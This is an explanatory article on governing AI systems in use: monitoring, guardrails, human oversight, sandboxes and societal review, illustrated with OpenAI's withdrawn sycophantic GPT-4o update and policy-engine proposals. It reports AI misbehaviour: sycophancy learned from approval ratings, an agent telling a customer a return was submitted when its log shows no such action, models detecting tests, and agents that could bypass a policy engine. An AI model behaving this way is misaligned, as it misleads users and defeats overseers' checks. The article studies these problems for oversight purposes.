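# Runtime governance of deployed AI systems: monitoring, guardrails, human oversight, regulatory sandboxes and societal review

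## What governing an AI system in use involves

Runtime governance is the set of rules, tools and institutions used to monitor, limit, correct or stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system while people are using it. They range from a few lines of code that block a payment to a court ruling two years after the harm. Engineers often use the term for the software alone. The paper *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) applies it to a software layer that checks a robot's actions throughout a task and lets a person step in. The broader sense also includes the staff, regulators, courts and members of the public who can change what a system does.

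Governing an AI system in use involves five components: monitoring, guardrails, human oversight that scales, regulatory sandboxes and societal review. An invented example helps show how they differ. An online shop receives 10,000 refund requests a day and hands them to an AI agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools such as databases, email or a command line. This agent can look up orders, write to customers and pay refunds. A software company built it and sells it to many shops.

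Under the European Union's AI Act, the software company is the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the shop is the deployer, which uses the system in its own work (European Commission, *Article 3*). A shop that builds its own agent around a purchased language model and runs it under its own name is both a provider and a deployer.

### Why testing before release is not enough

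Suppose the provider tested the agent on a thousand made-up complaints before selling it, and the agent handled 95 per cent of them correctly. That figure is useful, but it describes only one version of the agent on one set of complaints, usually in a single run.

An AI agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on the next. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks, five times per task. One set was τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, and averaged the scores over all tasks. The score for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that gets a refund right in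 four runs out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for every model, even though the team had turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output wherever that setting existed.

Wrong charges and refunds were also the most common rule violation on τ-bench for every model. The sample is small because the team kept only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks after other researchers found errors in the other 24. A language model judged the violations. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, but a single run through a test set cannot show whether an agent would decide the same case the same way again.

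Customers also phrase things in ways that testers did not think of. Rabanser and colleagues found that some models did noticeably worse when the same instructions were worded differently, while most coped well with failing tools. The shop may also rename a column in its order database, start selling abroad, or attract people who have learned which complaint gets a quick refund. When the provider replaces the underlying language model with a newer one, the earlier test results no longer describe the product the shop uses. In *Agile AI governance*, Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga claim that the most serious operational risks emerge after deployment, as systems adapt and interact. They give no figures to support that ranking, and Banifatemi works for Cognizant, whose monitoring product the article cites as an example.

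Agents add another difficulty because they choose their steps as they go. One run may look up the order, ask for a photograph of the broken kettle and then pay, while another may pay first. As Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) put it in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, there is no single behaviour to verify in advance. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards institute NIST.

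Better tests would help with much of this, though tests repeated after release are a form of monitoring. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeated runs, deliberately altered conditions and fresh tests over time. They also suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores before an agent moves from a pilot into full service.

### The five components

| Component | What it observes | What it can change | Who runs it | Time scale |
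|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Logs, outputs, complaints and effects across many cases | Nothing directly; it gives people or software a reason to act | Provider and deployer | Minutes to weeks |
| Guardrails | One input, output or proposed action | Whether that item goes through, and in what form | Provider or deployer, through software | Seconds or less |
| Scalable human oversight | Selected cases, samples and totals | Single decisions; the agent's settings or permissions | Trained staff, mostly the deployer's | Minutes to days |
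| Regulatory sandbox | Results of a supervised trial | The trial's conditions, and what the regulator allows afterwards | A regulator, with the company | Months to about two years |
| Societal review | Effects on people, including those the company does not measure | Public rules, compensation, the deployment itself | Affected people, courts, elected bodies, journalists, independent researchers | Months to years |

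**Monitoring** means measuring a system's behaviour and effects once it is in use. The shop might count refunds per hour, their average size, and how many customers write again about the same order. It needs the agent's action log as well as the conversations. In a simulated case in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026), a customer asked to return a kettle and a keyboard but keep a pet bed. The agent, which ran on the model Kimi-K2.6, identified the right items and repeatedly told the customer that the return request had been submitted. Its log showed only account and order lookups, so anyone who read only the chat would have wrongly counted the case as a success.

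A measurement has no effect unless it leads to a response. *AI Governance Control Stack for Operational Stability* (2026) makes this point about alerts, which need a named owner and an escalation path, meaning a way to pass a case from an automatic check to a person or body with authority to decide. The response can also be automatic. *AI Application Operations* (2026) describes trial releases in which the measurements determine whether a new version advances or the company returns the system to an earlier version, which is called a rollback. If the shop gave a new version of its agent 2 per cent of the requests and refunds per request doubled, it could go back to the old version before most customers had used the new one.

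A **guardrail** is an automatic check that allows, changes or blocks an input, output or action according to a stated norm, meaning a legal, organisational or social rule about what a system may do. (Some writers use the term more broadly. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025), for example, includes human review.) Some norms are easy to turn into code. The retail rules reproduced in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) require the agent to establish who the customer is, list the details of a return and get an explicit yes before it acts. The airline rules in *τ²-Bench* (2025) specify amounts, such as a certificate worth $100 per passenger for eligible customers who complain about a cancelled flight. In both tests the agent receives the rules as text, and it may misread or ignore them. A guardrail would be separate software that enforces such a rule, for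 instance by rejecting any refund over $50 that lacks an approval code.

Other norms are hard to handle this way, and some are bad norms. In one task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), an operator instructs its agent never to tell customers that a refund was denied, but to say that the request is with the finance department, even though nobody has sent it there. A guardrail that enforced this instruction would work as intended and mislead every customer whose refund was denied.

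Guardrails can also flag a harmless case as harmful (a false positive) or miss a harmful one (a false negative). Suppose 100 of the shop's 10,000 daily requests are fraudulent, and a fraud check catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 2 per cent of the 9,900 honest ones. That leaves 10 false negatives and 198 false positives, so more than two thirds of the flagged customers are honest. A stricter setting would normally catch more fraud but also flag more honest customers. How to balance the two is a business and moral decision that better engineering cannot eliminate.

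Those 288 flagged requests go to **human oversight**. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a deliberate activity in which designated people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. The paper distinguishes real-time work on single outputs, "systemic" work on patterns over days or weeks, and compliance work that enforces laws and contracts. At the shop, a clerk decides flagged refunds, a manager reads the weekly totals and asks the provider for changes, and a compliance officer checks the results against consumer law. The clerk needs the knowledge to recognise a bad decision and the power to reverse it. Gaube and colleagues warn that without that power, people are given responsibility for harm they cannot prevent.

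Oversight is scalable when a few people can oversee far more decisions than they could review one by one. At five minutes each, reviewing all 10,000 requests would take 833 hours a day, or about 104 people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewing only the 288 flagged requests takes 24 hours, or three people. A fourth person could check roughly 100 of the unflagged requests at random, but with only 10 frauds among those 9,712 requests, the sample would catch one about one day in ten. The arrangement is therefore affordable but slow to reveal what the fraud check misses.

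AI researchers use the similar phrase "scalable oversight" differently, to mean methods by which a weaker system can reliably supervise a stronger one, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the field. In debate, one such method, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges the arguments without having to master the task. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent may act faster than a person can review, or operate outside the reviewer's expertise. The shop has only the difficulty of speed and volume, since any clerk can judge a refund for a kettle. Solving the problem of expertise does not automatically solve the problem of volume, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that its authors know of no literature on how to scale specifically human oversight to large volumes of AI output. That paper is about code and experiments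 from automated research, where both difficulties occur together.

A **regulatory sandbox** is a time-limited trial of a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with some rules relaxed. A consumer-protection agency might let the shop's agent refuse refunds without human review for six months, for up to 5,000 customers, provided the shop reports every complaint. Such trials last from three months to two years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, and the regulator often writes up the lessons at the end.

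Programmers used the term "sandbox" before regulators did. NIST's glossary entry *Sandbox* defines it as a tightly controlled environment in which a program has few permissions and usually cannot reach the file system or the network. Ciarravano and Seferi (2026) trace the regulatory term to this usage, by way of trials in the financial sector. The two kinds of sandbox are only loosely similar, since the refund agent would handle pretend money in a computing sandbox but may pay or refuse real customers in a regulatory one. *Exploring the boundaries of AI regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act* (2026) notes that some regulatory sandboxes supply technical infrastructure and others supply none.

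Whether regulatory sandboxes count as runtime governance is debatable. Recital 139 of the EU AI Act places them in the development and pre-marketing phase. But the Act also allows sandboxes to include testing in real-world conditions, and for a customer whose refund an AI agent refuses during such a test, the system is already in use.

**Societal review** is scrutiny by affected people, elected bodies, courts, journalists or independent researchers, with some route to changing or ending a deployment. Suppose the agent refuses refunds more often to people who write in poor English. The shop's dashboard counts refunds and complaints but not customers' fluency, so nothing looks wrong. A consumer group compares 300 refusals, a newspaper prints the results, and a court orders the shop to pay. Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga recommend continuous feedback from civil society and affected communities,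 but they describe no procedure for that feedback to change a deployment. Courts do have such a route. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2024 American Bar Association article about a British Columbia tribunal that confirmed companies remain liable for information their chatbots give.

### Prevention, detection and correction

Safeguards do different jobs. Prevention stops an action before it takes effect, and detection reveals afterwards that it happened. Correction can mean changing the system so that the error does not recur or compensating the people it harmed, and it is easy to do one without the other. If the shop discovers on Friday that Monday's update made the agent reject valid claims, a rollback protects Saturday's customers, but customers turned away during the week still have no money until someone finds their claims in the log and pays them.

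A single component can do different jobs depending on when it acts. A clerk who reviews a refund before payment can prevent an error, but if the clerk reviews it the next morning, the review can only detect one. The value of prevention depends largely on whether the harm can be reversed. The shop can pay a wrongly refused refund a week late, but it can't undo the disclosure if the agent emails one customer's home address to another.

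Recent law draws part of this distinction. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, bans certain systems that can foreseeably produce non-consensual intimate images unless they have reasonable safeguards both to prevent that output and to correct observed or reported misuse. However, the explanatory text's list of measures "to prevent the generation of such material" includes not only runtime prompt guardrails but also abuse detection and notice-and-action mechanisms, which normally begin to work only after someone has misused the system. These mechanisms may well prevent later images, but for the person shown in the first one they serve as detection, and the provision on safeguards does not deal with compensation.

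Each of the first five cases below relies mainly on one component, which makes that component's strengths and faults easier to see. These cases are a withdrawn ChatGPT update, written rules for AI agents, permission prompts in a coding tool, a prescription trial in Utah and a welfare-fraud model in Amsterdam. California's robotaxis come next because all five components apply to the same vehicles. The EU's AI Act and an incident at an Australian Medicare portal follow, covering the legal duties that apply after launch and the reporting of failures.

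## Monitoring: the ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release a new version of GPT-4o, then the default language model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. By 28 April the company was withdrawing the new version because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them at the expense of honest answers. It praised weak ideas, fuelled users' anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse.

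Most of the detail comes from two OpenAI posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). Both are OpenAI's own accounts of its mistake, and the company published no test scores with them.

### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover such things as whether a reply is correct and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model handled memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together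 they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The company then ran its usual checks. Offline evaluations, which put a fixed set of prompts to the model, generally looked good. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users, and the group seemed to like it. The only warning came from staff who chat with each model before release. Some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

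OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec had an entire section against it. But no launch test measured whether the new model followed that section. Managers had to choose between good metrics and a few experts' unease, and they chose the metrics, which OpenAI later described as the wrong call.

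### Detection and rollback

The release reached everyone on Friday 25 April. Over the weekend OpenAI staff watched how people were using the new version and what they said about it, along with the company's own internal signals, and by Sunday they had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects quickly. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

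OpenAI does not say which signal led it to withdraw the update. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the rollback followed widespread complaints, some of them about the chatbot supporting outright delusions, and OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up. Public complaints probably played a large part in the decision. They came quickly because anyone could recognise the flattery in a single reply. Users would probably not have complained about a slight bias in financial advice that was visible only across thousands of conversations, because they would not have noticed it.

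The rollback stopped the fault from spreading further. OpenAI does not mention, in either account, any attempt to find people who had already acted on the model's encouragement.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer an opt-in trial phase, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. Nearly all of these measures take place before release, although OpenAI conceded that its tests would not catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot subtler problems.

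### Why approval can rise while answers get worse

Suppose a hundred people each show a chatbot a business plan, and ten of the plans are bad. One version of the chatbot points out the flaws, and four of those ten people give it a thumbs-up. Another version praises every plan, and nine of the ten give it a thumbs-up. If the other ninety people rate both versions alike, the second version's approval is five percentage points higher, but ten people wrongly believe their plans are good. They may not discover the mistake until a year later, when the chatbot is no longer asking them to rate its response.

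OpenAI's A/B test relied on signs of users' approval, namely thumbs ratings, choices between two replies and usage patterns. Thumbs ratings had also helped to train the update, so the test could hardly have revealed that the model had learned partly to win approval. Participants in workshops that Rao and colleagues held for NIST cited the general form of this problem, Goodhart's law, under which a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

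Ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. A language model flagged those in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for the user or take over personal decisions. In all three groups, moderate and severe cases received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. Approval was also above average where users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. Ratings can therefore help detect harms that users notice before rating a conversation, but they can miss false beliefs that users are pleased with.

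That evidence is limited because each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a franker reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer and supplies a reward signal in training. When they selected the replies it scored highest on 360 artificial prompts, the rate of disempowering replies changed little. Raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may therefore be a worse guide than a more carefully built signal, which would fit OpenAI's explanation of what went wrong in April.

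### What other signals can detect

A random sample of conversations includes users who never press a feedback button or complain. It works well for common faults but is slow to reveal rare ones. If a fault occurs in one conversation in a thousand, a reviewer who reads 1,000 conversations will find one case on average, but has a 37 per cent chance of finding none.

Companies therefore use automatic classifiers, usually language models with written criteria, to search far more conversations than people could read. As with the shop's fraud check, many of their alarms are false, and the share of false alarms grows as the harm gets rarer. Suppose a harm occurs in 0.1 per cent of conversations, and a detector catches 99 per cent of the harmful conversations (its sensitivity) but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). Among 100,000 conversations, 100 are harmful, and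 the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9 per cent, are correct.

If p is the share of conversations that are harmful, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is sp / (sp + f(1 − p)). For a harm found in one conversation in 10,000, about 1 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. For half its alarms to be correct when 0.1 per cent of conversations are harmful, as in the original example, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1 per cent, a tenth of its current rate.

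A second check on the flagged conversations can help a great deal. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 98 true alarms and 10 false ones. But two language models reading the same ambiguous chat will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

Rarity also distorts estimates of how common a harm is. The detector above flags 1.1 per cent of conversations, eleven times the true rate. Analysts can subtract the false alarms they expect, but they have to know the false-positive rate very precisely. If they assume it is 1 per cent, they expect about 1,000 false alarms in 100,000 conversations. If it is actually 0.9 per cent, the detector produces only about 998 alarms in total, real cases included, and the harm seems not to exist.

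How much a false alarm matters depends on the response it triggers. In September 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models. If the software misreads a chat, the user gets a different model for a while, which does little harm, but calling the police on the same evidence would be more serious.

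Outcomes for people are the hardest thing to measure because they usually occur after the log ends. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) started from the outcome instead, using logs from 19 people, many of them members of a support group, who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages, and chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of theirs. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations, but the researchers could not tell whether such talk prolonged the conversations or resulted from their length. Because the participants were selected for having reported harm, the study also cannot show how often the harm occurs among users in general.

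### Sycophancy and distress in live use

OpenAI published its first live figures on sycophancy with the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report that accompanies the model, describes scoring replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the average score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the share of sycophantic replies in a random sample fell by 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for paying ones. OpenAI did not give the underlying rates for these live tests. If the grader used in training resembled the one used for measurement, Goodhart's law would also apply to the sycophancy scores.

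In October OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how many users show signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal planning, or unusually strong attachment to the chatbot. Anthropic's study covers 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Its main measure is "disempowerment potential", the possibility that a conversation will distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, whether or not it does.

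| Developer and period | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Weekly users with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Weekly users with signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |
| Anthropic, December 2025 (Sharma and colleagues) | Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs, for example where Claude confirms a delusion | 0.076% |
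| Anthropic, December 2025 (Sharma and colleagues) | Conversations with signs that the user had adopted or acted on a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Anthropic, December 2025 (Sharma and colleagues) | Conversations with signs of severe vulnerability in the user | About 0.3% |

The two companies' percentages are not comparable, because OpenAI counted users and Anthropic counted conversations. Even OpenAI's own figures depend on the unit, since it found possible psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users but only 0.01 per cent of messages. The Decoder calculated that, with about 800 million weekly users, 0.07 per cent is roughly 560,000 people and 0.15 per cent is 1.2 million. OpenAI cautions that the categories overlap and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

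The rare-event problem applies to Anthropic's figures. Its classifier came within one level of a human rater's judgement in over 95 per cent of cases. But the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so the classifier can label a conversation severe when a person would call it moderate and still pass this test. The reported rate is 0.076 per cent, or about eight in 10,000 conversations, so even a few such errors per 10,000 would change it substantially. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. They think their figures for beliefs and actions that did change are probably a lower bound, since people seldom return to a chat to report regret.

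OpenAI also estimated that a ChatGPT update, dated 3 October in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), cut replies that fell short of the company's guidelines by 65 to 80 per cent compared with the August version of GPT-5. Psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 replies found a smaller improvement, 39 to 52 per cent, but they compared the new model with GPT-4o and looked only at difficult cases. They agreed with each other on whether a reply was acceptable 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Some of the uncertainty in these measurements therefore comes from disagreement about what a good answer is, which a better classifier would not remove.

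### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside OpenAI can recalculate the share of users in distress, because the conversations are private, but outsiders can test the product. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a user drawn to conspiracies, grand delusions or pseudoscience. Two research assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, including sycophancy, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help.

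In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behaviour as GPT-4o. This supports OpenAI's claim of improvement, though not its exact percentages. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per reply, but the test scenarios were designed to provoke such behaviour, so it could still have fallen sharply in everyday use.

The team also found that testing a model through its API, an interface for software, can give misleading results. Most outside researchers test this way because typing into the chat window is slow. In the chat window, GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times more often than through the API and showed about half as much harmful behaviour, although OpenAI describes the API versions used here as equivalents of the chat models.

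Results also went out of date quickly. In August 2025, GPT-5 tested through the API showed roughly ten times more harmful than helpful behaviour. By early October, the balance had reversed by a similar margin under the same model name. OpenAI's update of 3 October may explain some of the change, but the published test dates are too vague to confirm this. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* concludes that benchmarking for safety is "practically for naught". One comparison on 14 opening prompts is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but it shows why audit results need dates and why developers should announce their updates.

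The audit has its own weaknesses. The simulated user may not behave like a real one, many real conversations are much longer than 20 turns, and the two human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 across the eight behaviours). The audit can show that ChatGPT responds badly to a certain kind of conversation, but not how many people have such conversations.

### The gaps that NIST found

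The difficulties in the ChatGPT case are common, judging by NIST AI 800-4, a report that Rao and colleagues published in March 2026. They held three workshops in April and May 2025 with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments and excerpts from the papers by theme. The report lists what practitioners find difficult, but does not rank the problems by severity or test remedies.

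Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories:

- Functionality: whether the system still works as intended.
- Operations: whether the service runs consistently.
- Human factors: whether people get good-quality output and can understand the system.
- Security: whether it resists attack and misuse.
- Compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and internal rules.
- Large-scale impacts: whether it promotes "human flourishing".

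The categories help explain how a company can monitor a great deal and still miss a fault. During the April update, ChatGPT was running normally and nobody had attacked it, so operational and security monitoring showed no fault. Workshop participants raised sycophancy under human factors. Human factors made up a larger share of their comments than of the published literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the category. Companies often know little about who their users are, what they intend or how a chatbot changes their behaviour over time. One participant warned that pop-up surveys do not help much, because most people ignore them and those who answer tend to be unhappy.

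Participants also complained that they have no trusted standards for deciding what to measure, which tools work or what to do when a measurement looks wrong. Without such standards, OpenAI had to improvise in April 2025, when the testers' impressions conflicted with the A/B results.

Poor information sharing makes it harder for one company to learn from another's failure. A developer may not know how people use its model inside another company's product, and that company may not know what changed in the model. Trade secrets, fear of legal liability and confidentiality promises to customers discourage disclosure. Some laws require companies to monitor their systems or report serious incidents, but participants saw few incentives to share anything voluntarily. They noted that collections of AI incidents depend heavily on press coverage.

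Limited visibility is a related problem. Outside evaluators often cannot inspect a model's internal workings or training data, and an employer cannot see what staff type into a chatbot on their personal accounts. More access would help in both cases but would often expose private information.

### Privacy and aggregated analysis

People tell chatbots about illnesses, abusive partners and thoughts of suicide. To find out whether its system harms these people, a company has to examine the conversations they would least want a stranger to read. Rao and colleagues, writing about reports on AI agents, note that the times and details in a log can identify someone even if it contains no names.

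Developers reply that they can study patterns without having employees read individual chats. Anthropic's study used a tool called Clio for this. A small language model first discarded largely irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest and briefly described the relevant behaviour in each. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group with illustrative phrases instead of word-for-word quotations. The researchers could learn that a group of users kept asking Claude for romantic messages to send, without seeing what any one of them had written.

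This addresses the worry about curious employees better than the objection to surveillance, because software still processes every conversation and the company still holds the originals for a time. Less detail also limits what researchers can learn, which Clio's developers call a trade-off between privacy and granularity. Sharma and colleagues could not follow users from one conversation to the next, so they could not see whether a user's beliefs hardened over weeks. They also found that the group summaries did not always match the underlying chats. Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, they had to study the trend over the year in conversations that users had chosen to rate, which may contain a higher share of problems.

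The study found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025. It could not determine whether Claude had changed, people had begun to confide in it more, or different people were pressing the feedback buttons. Following the same users over time might separate these explanations, but it would require the personal records that aggregated analysis is meant to avoid. A summary of thousands of chats also cannot help the person in any one of them. To move a distressed user to a different model, as OpenAI does, software has to identify that user's conversation while it is happening.

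## Guardrails: written rules that check an AI agent's actions

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to prepare a quarterly report. The agent reads customer records and emails the report to an outside consultant. The company allows both steps, but together they may disclose confidential data. Monitoring might reveal the leak the next morning. To prevent it, a guardrail has to check the email before it is sent and take into account what the agent has already read.

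Kaptein and colleagues based a March 2026 proposal on this kind of check. They call the sequence of steps an agent takes on a task its execution path. A step may be calling a language model, calling a tool such as a database, or delegating work to another agent. They argue that the violations companies care about usually lie in the sequence, so inspecting one step at a time will miss them.

A policy, in their scheme, is a function that returns a number from 0 to 1, the probability that the agent's next action would break a particular rule. It has four inputs:

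- The agent: its identity and registered details, such as its purpose and owner.
- The path so far: the steps the agent has completed on this task.
- The proposed action: its type and content, but not its result, which nobody knows yet.
- The shared state: relevant facts about all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have read which kinds of data.

The shared state matters when no single agent's log shows the problem. A bank must keep its traders from learning about deals its advisers are working on. If an advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then asks a trading agent for help, each may be acting within its own permissions. The software can detect the breach only if it tracks what both agents have seen.

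### Why prompts and permissions fall short

Many companies write their rules into the agent's prompt. An agent that has read "never email customer data without approval" is less likely to do so, but if it tries anyway, nothing stops it. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) gave Gemma 4, a fairly small open-weight model, the airline rules from τ²-bench, the simulated customer-service test, with no guardrail. Of the model's 353 calls to tools that change bookings or other records, 66.3 per cent broke at least one of the rules they checked. A stronger model would probably break fewer rules, but the prompt still would not block the remaining violations.

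Access permissions are enforced, so an agent without permission to send email cannot send any. However, they usually depend only on who is acting and the type of action. The agent with the quarterly report can therefore either email anything it has read or email nothing at all.

Other researchers have built rules that take history into account. One example is *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system developed mainly at Google. If a user asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week", a list of permitted tools would let the agent send any amount to anyone. Sapien instead writes a policy for that one task, which requires the agent to read the transaction history first and then lets it pay only a sender and an amount that appear in last week's entries.

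*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that records which earlier messages and documents may have influenced each action. One of FORGE's example rules blocks an email to an outsider only when the email depends on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file.

### The policy engine and its score

Kaptein and colleagues describe a policy engine, software that intercepts each action an agent proposes and evaluates every relevant policy. The engine can allow the action, block it and end the task, or pause the task to give the agent a hint or ask a person for approval. This works only if the agent cannot bypass the engine. An agent that can write and run its own code might do so by, for example, sending an email directly. If the engine fails, the company has to choose between stopping its agents and letting them run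 unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues recommend stopping them wherever the law requires guarantees.

The engine combines the policies' results into one score. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the separate policies return, the score is

v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Suppose the agent is about to email its report. It has read data with a sensitivity of 3 out of 5, so the policy against leaks returns 0.6. It has used 40 of its 200 permitted steps, so the policy on task length returns 0.2. Nobody has approved the email, so the approval policy returns 1. The score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 × 0 = 1, and the engine requests approval. Once a person approves the email, the approval policy returns 0 and the score falls to 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.68.

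That is still high. If the company had set the engine to block everything above 0.5, the engine would block an email that a person had just approved, because approval does not change the sensitivity result. The 0.2 is also hard to interpret as a probability, since an agent at step 40 of 200 has not exceeded any limit.

The formula gives the true probability of at least one violation only if the violations are independent. If 0.6 and 0.2 were real probabilities, the combined probability could be anywhere from 0.6 (if the rarer violation only occurred together with the other) to 0.8 (if the two never occurred together). The score also rises with the number of policies. Ten policies that each return 0.1 produce a score of 0.65, so an engine may block an action even when each policy returns only a low value.

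The company sets one risk budget for all its agents, which limits the expected total of their tasks' final scores. Kaptein and colleagues describe a budget of 0.1 as tolerating, on average, a tenth of a rule-breaking task at any moment. The emailed report alone would use almost seven times that amount. An engine could meet any budget by blocking all work, so the stated aim is to get as much useful work as possible within the budget. The proposal does not specify which tasks to stop when the budget runs out. If the engine stops a task at a score of 1, a literal reading of the proposal also counts that task as a full violation, even though the forbidden action never took place.

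Kaptein and colleagues report no experiment, and Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that develops a policy engine of this kind. The researchers acknowledge that the scores need calibration: when a policy returns 0.7, about 70 per cent of such actions should turn out to be violations. Checking this would require many records of agents' work with the real violations marked, and too few of these exist so far. Kyvvu's product treats the scores as indications of severity. For now, the budget is therefore more an aspiration than a working control. But six of the paper's eight example policies give a plain yes or no, for instance on whether approval is on record, and a company could use those without probabilities.

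### Tests of hand-written rules

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) tested rules of this plainer kind. Each rule specifies a triggering event, the conditions to check and the response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, one rule requires the user to confirm the payment if the recipient is not a family member. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action or make the model reconsider its plan.

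In the first test, the team gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, such as posting sensitive files online. The agent refused many but planned to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79 per cent. Wang and colleagues claim over 90 per cent. The rate is 91 per cent if two categories are excluded because the agent's programs turned out not to contain the intended bug. The researchers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless. Because every instruction was risky, the test does not measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

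Without rules, an agent controlling a robot completed up to 79 per cent of the hazardous tasks in a category, such as breaking or dropping things. With rules, it completed none in any of the ten categories, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. Rules also kept a self-driving system within traffic law in all eight scenarios tested. Checking the conditions took less than three milliseconds on average, in tasks that lasted about 10 to 25 seconds. If a rule requires a person's confirmation, the agent must also wait for the reply.

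The team had detailed descriptions of the risks when it wrote the rules, so the tests measure how well rules work against risks that someone has already listed. This is an easier problem than a company faces with a new agent.

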